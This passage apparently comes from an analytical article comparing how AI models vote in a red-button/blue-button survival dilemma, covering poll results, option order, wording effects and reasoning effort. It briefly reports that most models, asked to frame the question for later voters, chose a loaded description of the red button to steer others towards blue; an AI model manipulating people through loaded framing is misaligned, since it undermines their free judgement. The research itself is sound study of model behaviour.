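| Colours swapped, threshold of at least 50% | 4 | 1 |
| Individual wording | 5 | 0 |
| Choose a framing for later voters, then a button | 46 | 42 |
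| A coin flip settles ties, and the designer will make either choice look bad | 45 | 36 |

Blue got 51% of the vote in both large polls on Urban's question, but seven of the 24 models that appear once in each poll changed sides, five from blue to red and two from red to blue. Both polls listed blue first, so option order can't explain the changes. GPT-5 argued for blue in one poll because a plan for everyone to press red fails if even a few people press blue. In the other poll it chose red because red is never worse for the person who presses it. Three Grok models each appear twice in the first poll, with one vote for each button. The two entries may be versions with and without reasoning.

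The small polls on option order are weak evidence because each model voted only once in each. GPT-5.5 chose the second option both times, voting blue when Opper listed red first and red when Opper listed blue first. But order may not explain the change, because GPT-5.5 had also split its votes between the two large polls, where the order stayed the same.

The Claude models were more consistent, and all of them voted blue in both large polls. Claude Opus 4.7 also chose the threshold option when Opper swapped the colours, so its answer doesn't seem to depend on the word "blue". But Opus 4.7 and four other models chose red when Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate* used an individual wording. Two of those four, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6, had already chosen red under the collective wording, and the other two had given both answers.

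Like Wang and Zhang's individual wording, the text in that debate omitted the statement that blue pressers survive if there are enough of them. GPT-5.5 explained that blue had "no stated benefit over red", and Kimi K2.6 made the same point. This suggests that the omission may matter, as well as the change from "everyone" to "you".

In the poll on framings, Opper let each model decide how later voters would see the question. The most popular choice, with 25 of 46 votes, was to describe the red button as one that "genocides the blue button pushers" and then press blue. A model that expects this description to produce a blue majority has a good reason to press blue. But 11 of the 13 models that kept the neutral description also pressed blue, a much higher share than in the ordinary polls. Blue also did well when Opper warned of an experimenter who would reword the question to make either choice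 look bad. Drawing attention to the wording may make models more likely to press blue, though the polls also used different panels of models.

### Quick answers and longer reasoning

Some models write out intermediate steps before they answer. In their appendix, Wang and Zhang separate the replies that included these steps from those that did not.

| Replies | Threshold option, individual wording | Threshold option, collective wording |
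|---|---|---|
| Without visible reasoning (1,278 per wording) | 5.4% | 81.1% |
| With visible reasoning (362 per wording) | 0.3% | 25.4% |

The gap between wordings is 76 points without visible reasoning and 25 points with it. The two rows may contain different models, so reasoning may not be the cause of the difference. Some models also reason without showing it.

In *Red Button, Blue Button*, Agarwal (2026) compared models within the same families at different levels of reasoning effort. Models often leaned towards blue when they answered quickly and more often chose red after longer reasoning, usually on the grounds that red is dominant. Agarwal suggests that training models to be helpful teaches them cooperative habits, while training on mathematics and code teaches them to ignore the story and look for the best move. Agarwal gives no counts and warns that small changes in wording also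 change the answers.

A simpler possibility is that reasoning helps a model notice that pressing red guarantees survival, which the collective wording leaves implicit. In the larger Opper poll, at least four of the 25 explanations for blue included the mistaken assumption that red pressers might die if blue won. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, wrote that red put one's survival at risk "if the majority pick blue". But o3, a model trained to reason, made the same mistake in the other poll, so reasoning doesn't always prevent it. A model can also acknowledge the guarantee and still choose blue, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in both polls.

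Comparisons of reasoning effort can also be misleading because a model may reason less than its setting allows. Huang found that Claude Sonnet 5 did no reasoning in 99.1% of calls on a low-effort setting. When models did reason at length, only some biases shrank. Maximum effort cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's bias towards the last answer from 13 points to 2, but its bias related to the words "yes" and "no" persisted.

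More consistent answers are not necessarily safer for the group. Under the collective wording, everyone would have survived if only the replies without visible reasoning had counted as votes. If only the replies with visible reasoning had counted, the 25% of voters who chose the threshold option would have died. Under the individual wording, almost nobody in the group that reasoned would have died. A collective wording is most dangerous when reasoning has persuaded most of a group, but not nearly all, to choose the safe option.

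### From models to people

Wang and Zhang's texts had no colours, political parties or toddlers, yet most families still reversed their majority choice, so a large effect does not require those features. The direction of the reversal also fits the earlier account of what each wording makes obvious. Models took the safe option when the text stated its guarantee, and usually took the threshold option when the text stated what a majority could achieve. Researchers could test the same prediction on people.

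The models' percentages are a poor guide to what people would do, because they depend on which models were tested. Under the collective wording, 77% of the model replies that gave a choice were for the threshold option, the same as blue's share among YouGov respondents who picked a button. But just over a fifth of the models' replies showed reasoning, and the threshold option was far less common among those. A panel with more models that show reasoning could have given a red majority under the same text.

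A model also has no life to lose. Wang and Zhang asked each one to imagine being a living person, and its reply may reflect how its developer trained it to talk about self-sacrifice. Some replies may repeat what people have written about the buttons. Sonar Pro's explanation for choosing red in one Opper poll contains numbered citations to outside sources. Wang and Zhang also asked models to answer with a single letter, not to forecast the vote, so their results can't show whether the collective wording increased the weight models gave to other people's lives or raised their estimates of how many people would choose B.

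Models may react more strongly to wording than people do. Montero-Porras and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Cherep, Maes and Singh in which suggestions and preselected options sometimes influenced AI agents much more than they influence people. Huang cites a 2025 study in which models gave contradictory answers to "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?" far more often than people's sensitivity to framing would predict. If the button question follows the same pattern, the gap between its two wordings would be much smaller among people than the 64.5 points found in models.
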